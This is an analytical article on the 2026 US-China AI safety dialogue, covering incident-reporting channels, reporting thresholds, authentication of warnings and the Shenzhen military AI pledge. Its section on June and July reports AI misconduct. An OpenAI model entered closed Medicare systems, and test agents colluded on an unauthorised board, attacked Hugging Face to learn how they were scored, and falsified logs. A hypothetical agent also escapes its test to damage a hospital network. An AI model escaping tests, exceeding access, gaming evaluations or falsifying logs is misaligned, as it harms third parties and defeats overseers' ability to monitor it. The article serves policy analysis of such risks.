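Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent also spoke of the channel but did not say whether it was working yet.

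A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange, which analysts expected around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times). Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI, and Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a press conference the next day, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026).

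The presidents did discuss AI in the promised month, and either government could count that as the exchange. Press reports from the summit and the following days mention neither a separate session where specialists compared tests or incidents nor an announcement that the channel had opened. Officials may have met without announcing it.

The experts VOA interviewed beforehand would have considered it a success if the two sides had merely begun to exchange information about recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Chris McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

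### What OpenAI's agents did in June and July

The two governments had recent incidents to discuss. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that are closed to the public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

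In July OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

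That attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, helped contain the attack. Xiao takes this as a sign of how important international cooperation is when AI fails. This is weak evidence, because using an open model requires no cooperation from its developer or either government.

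Neither incident set the United States against China, since Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is based in New York. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government might have spent a week facing an attack from American computers that nobody in the US government could explain.

### From the company to its government

Suppose an American company is training an agent to search medical databases. The agent gets out of its test network, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and copies files so fast that the system for laboratory results stops working, and doctors have to postpone operations. Nobody in the United States ordered this or knows about it yet.

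The company first has to notice the incident and then establish that the agent is its own. The hospital's records may show only a rented computer in a third country. Because the agents in July falsified logs, the company needs a full record of what its agents do, stored where they cannot change it. Both American and Chinese companies can keep such records for agents on their own computers, but not for an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded. Many leading Chinese models, such as those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are open-weight. If the roles were reversed and the agent ran on one of these models, the developer might know nothing about the incident, and Beijing would have to ask whoever rented out the computers.

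The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so an intrusion like the one in Australia would probably not qualify on that ground. The reports also go to a state office rather than to the officials who deal with Beijing.

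Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The hospital in Chengdu would probably have to report its failure the same day, but the rules do not clearly oblige a Chinese company to report that its own agent has damaged a network abroad. Neither government has said whether it will add a duty to report such damage.

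Beijing would learn of the failure from the hospital within hours, while Washington might wait days for the company to report it. The American message would arrive too late to serve as a warning, but it would still be worth sending to let Beijing know that the cause was an accident. A channel between governments cannot shorten an 84-day delay inside a company, or between a company and the officials it should tell.

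### Which incidents should count

The US government now has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. The two governments have not published a threshold for reporting incidents, but three American experts suggested to VOA what should trigger a report.

Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She adds that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

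The table applies these suggestions to several incidents, as if the victim were always in the other country.

| Incident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Leaders told quickly (Sisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Depends on the cost | Probably not |
| Laboratory system in Chengdu fails | Yes | Yes | Only if hospitals count as critical enough |
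| Agent enters a nuclear command network and changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent escapes its test but stays inside the company | No | No | No |

Chan's trigger would produce few enough warnings for people to take each one seriously. But it would miss the agent in the nuclear network, which has harmed nobody but could frighten a government more than any of the other cases. Triolo's trigger would catch it, along with many intrusions that matter little. The suggestions work better combined, as levels of reporting. Technical staff could report any unauthorised access within a few days, serious harm would require an immediate call, and anything near nuclear forces would go straight to the leaders.

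Xiao's longer list of subjects for such communication includes unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly found vulnerabilities, even where no foreign network has been harmed. Governments would have little reason to comply with a duty to report all of these, because the other side could seldom find out about an incident that stayed inside a laboratory. The list would suit a voluntary exchange better.

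The two governments may also prefer different levels out of self-interest. Both incidents above involved an American company, so under Triolo's trigger Washington might have to disclose incidents first and most often. Beijing might like that at first, but less so once Chinese AI agents are as widespread and capable as American ones.

### Who answers, and how they know who is calling

Bessent leads for the United States and has dealt with He Lifeng on AI, so the senior contacts exist. Neither government has named an agency or staff to work below them. Triolo expects the channel to need technical people, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. That would suggest CAISI on the American side and perhaps the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side, although neither has much experience of contacting a rival government in an emergency.

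Xiao proposes a smaller first step, in which the relevant agencies in each country designate emergency contact points. These could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism as the dialogue matures. The two governments can exchange names and telephone numbers without first agreeing on anything else, but if several agencies each have a contact, none may feel responsible. In the hospital case, the American official might have to choose among Chinese regulators, police and health officials. A single desk on each side, staffed at all times, would be safer.

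The person at that desk also needs advance permission to confirm a message and say what is known. Calls on the military lines between Washington and Beijing went unanswered partly because Chinese officers lacked that permission. Regular test messages would also help, as they did on the Moscow hotline.

Keeping the AI dialogue inside the trade mechanism helps because its officials meet often and can reach their presidents. But it also ties the channel to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. If the trade talks break down, the two sides may stop speaking about AI as well, unless the contact points have separate staff and instructions.

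The official in Beijing must then check that the message is genuine. A forger could pose as the US government and report that an American AI agent was loose in a Chinese power grid, hoping that engineers would switch off parts of the grid. The usual protection is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the receiver can check with a matching public key. Officials could exchange the public keys in person at a meeting of the dialogue. Colin Kahl had already proposed agreed checks on official messages, but neither government has announced any for this channel.

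A signature proves who sent a message, but not whether it is true. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could still call the attack an accident in a signed message.

### What the warning would contain

In the Chengdu case a useful first message would be short:

- An agent under test entered the hospital's network without permission, and nobody ordered it to.
- It first gained access at a stated time and came from listed network addresses.
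- The company has stopped this agent, and is checking whether copies are running elsewhere.
- The hospital should block the addresses and keep its records.
- The company does not yet know what the agent copied.

The last item matters because a government that waits for a complete account will send its warning too late. Qi Haotian's proposed format covers much of the rest, and Chinese industry is drafting a common format for AI threats, but the two governments have not said they will use either.

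The message leaves out how capable the model is and how the company trained it. Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead in AI, and Beijing does not need these details to repair a hospital. EconoTimes reports that Chan similarly thinks cooperation might start with limited, nonsensitive technical information, although he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

How the agent got in is harder for Washington to share. If the agent used an unknown flaw in common hospital software, the hospital needs to close it, but Chinese hackers could use the same flaw against American hospitals. Until the software's maintainers had a fix ready, Washington could give the hospital temporary advice, such as disconnecting one machine. China also has secrets to protect, because a detailed reply would show how poorly the hospital defends its network.

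Triolo thinks such a channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two sides could promise to use what they learn only to contain the incident, and not to publish it without consent. Neither could check that the other's intelligence services kept the promise, so each would do best to send only information whose misuse it could tolerate.

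### The reply and the review

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, a technical event could look like an attack even after a warning had arrived.

In the hospital case, Beijing should at least confirm receipt within an agreed time and say whether the agent is still active in the network. It could compare the listed times and addresses with the hospital's records. A match would show that the Americans were willing to identify themselves, which most attackers avoid, but it would not prove that the event was an accident, because a deliberate attacker would know the same facts. The company could support its account by paying for the damage and letting investigators from both countries see part of its stored record.

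A promise not to retaliate until the other side has had a few hours to explain would also be valuable, but it would be hard to get because neither military would want to limit its options during a real attack.

Some weeks later, officials and engineers from both countries would review the case, asking why the company took so long, whether the threshold was right and whether the advice had helped. The yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement reviewed incidents involving warships in this way. Neither September text provides for a review, but the two sides could hold one as part of the AI dialogue. They could practise on the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, which would reveal few secrets because so much about both is already public.

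### Bessent's account of the military pledge

Bessent announced the agreement on military AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and worded it in more than one way. He first said that people should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported.

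The first of these promises covers every military decision, while the others cover only major actions, and the last concerns only how an operation begins.

| Use of AI | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a war with missile strikes on air bases | Yes | Yes |
| Shutting down a country's power grid by cyberattack | Yes | Arguable, because nobody fires a shot |
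| Choosing targets for a drone swarm after a commander has ordered the attack | Yes, if choosing a target is a decision | Arguable, because a person started the operation |
| Firing from one patrol drone at one boat | Yes | Probably not |
| Shooting down an incoming missile with a ship's automatic gun | Yes, unless the parties agree an exception | Probably not |
| Planning supply routes | Yes, read literally | No |

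The broad version is hard to believe, because it would require a person to take part in every shot from a ship's missile defences and in much routine work. The narrow version is easier to believe, but it would leave out the case that experts in both countries have worried about for years, in which one drone fires on one vessel and the other government assumes the shot was ordered. A small action can still lead to a war, so the number of weapons involved is a poor test of what is "major". The two governments could instead ask whether the other side might answer with force. By that test, the patrol drone belongs on the list and the missile defence gun mostly does not, because the gun fires at something already heading for the ship.

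"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who presses a button whenever the software tells him to is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must keep, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their enemies. An army with that aim will be tempted to limit the time people spend on each decision. Liao also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or prolong a war. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams' war games could supply some.

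According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese accounts of the meeting instead report Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the English wording of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is broader than Bessent's version, because it is not confined to the military, and vaguer, because it forbids nothing in particular. It is also something Xi called for rather than something both leaders agreed to. Xi had used similar words in Washington in September.

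The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent. Xi may well have accepted a sentence about military decisions in conversation, and Chinese officials may have seen no need to publish it. But without a published Chinese text, Chinese officers cannot look up what Xi is supposed to have promised, and American diplomats cannot hold Beijing to it. The Shenzhen pledge covers more than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment, because after Lima both governments published the same sentence.

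Bessent runs the US Treasury, which has no authority over weapons. The White House had published no account of the meeting by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. It also did not answer a request for comment on the agreement before Frudd's report appeared. On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command could operate within the narrow version of the pledge with few changes.

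The United States could make the pledge more definite through its own laws without waiting for China. According to Frudd, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June meant to keep people accountable for what military AI does and to preserve soldiers' own skills. Congress had not passed either bill when Bessent spoke.

### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and the new rule restricts this. It also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department helped draft it while he was preparing the AI dialogue.

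China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi still went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking office in 2013. The Chinese account of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips.

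This is the clearest case so far of AI talks continuing despite a new restriction, because the restriction concerned AI itself and came so close to the meeting. It counts against the fear that Beijing will refuse to discuss safety whenever Washington restricts technology. It also fits the view that safety talks and technology restrictions can be kept separate if neither side tries to trade one for the other.

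The test was easy in some respects. China was hosting the APEC summit, and cancelling the meeting with Trump would have spoiled its own event. Beijing also wanted him to stop further controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for this, since officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions within his administration. China would have neither reason to keep a meeting of engineers on how to report AI incidents, and such a meeting is much easier to cancel. China cancelled the maritime safety talks in 2022.

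Trump said after the summit that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips, though he left open the sale of older ones. He suggested to Fox News that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. For now, Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said China was ordering few of them because it wanted to build its own.

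Both governments could still escalate. China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which electronics manufacturers need, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and analysts told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised Xi. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. If they publish the military pledge there, or name the officials who will answer the incident channel, the AI talks will have produced something that outsiders can check.
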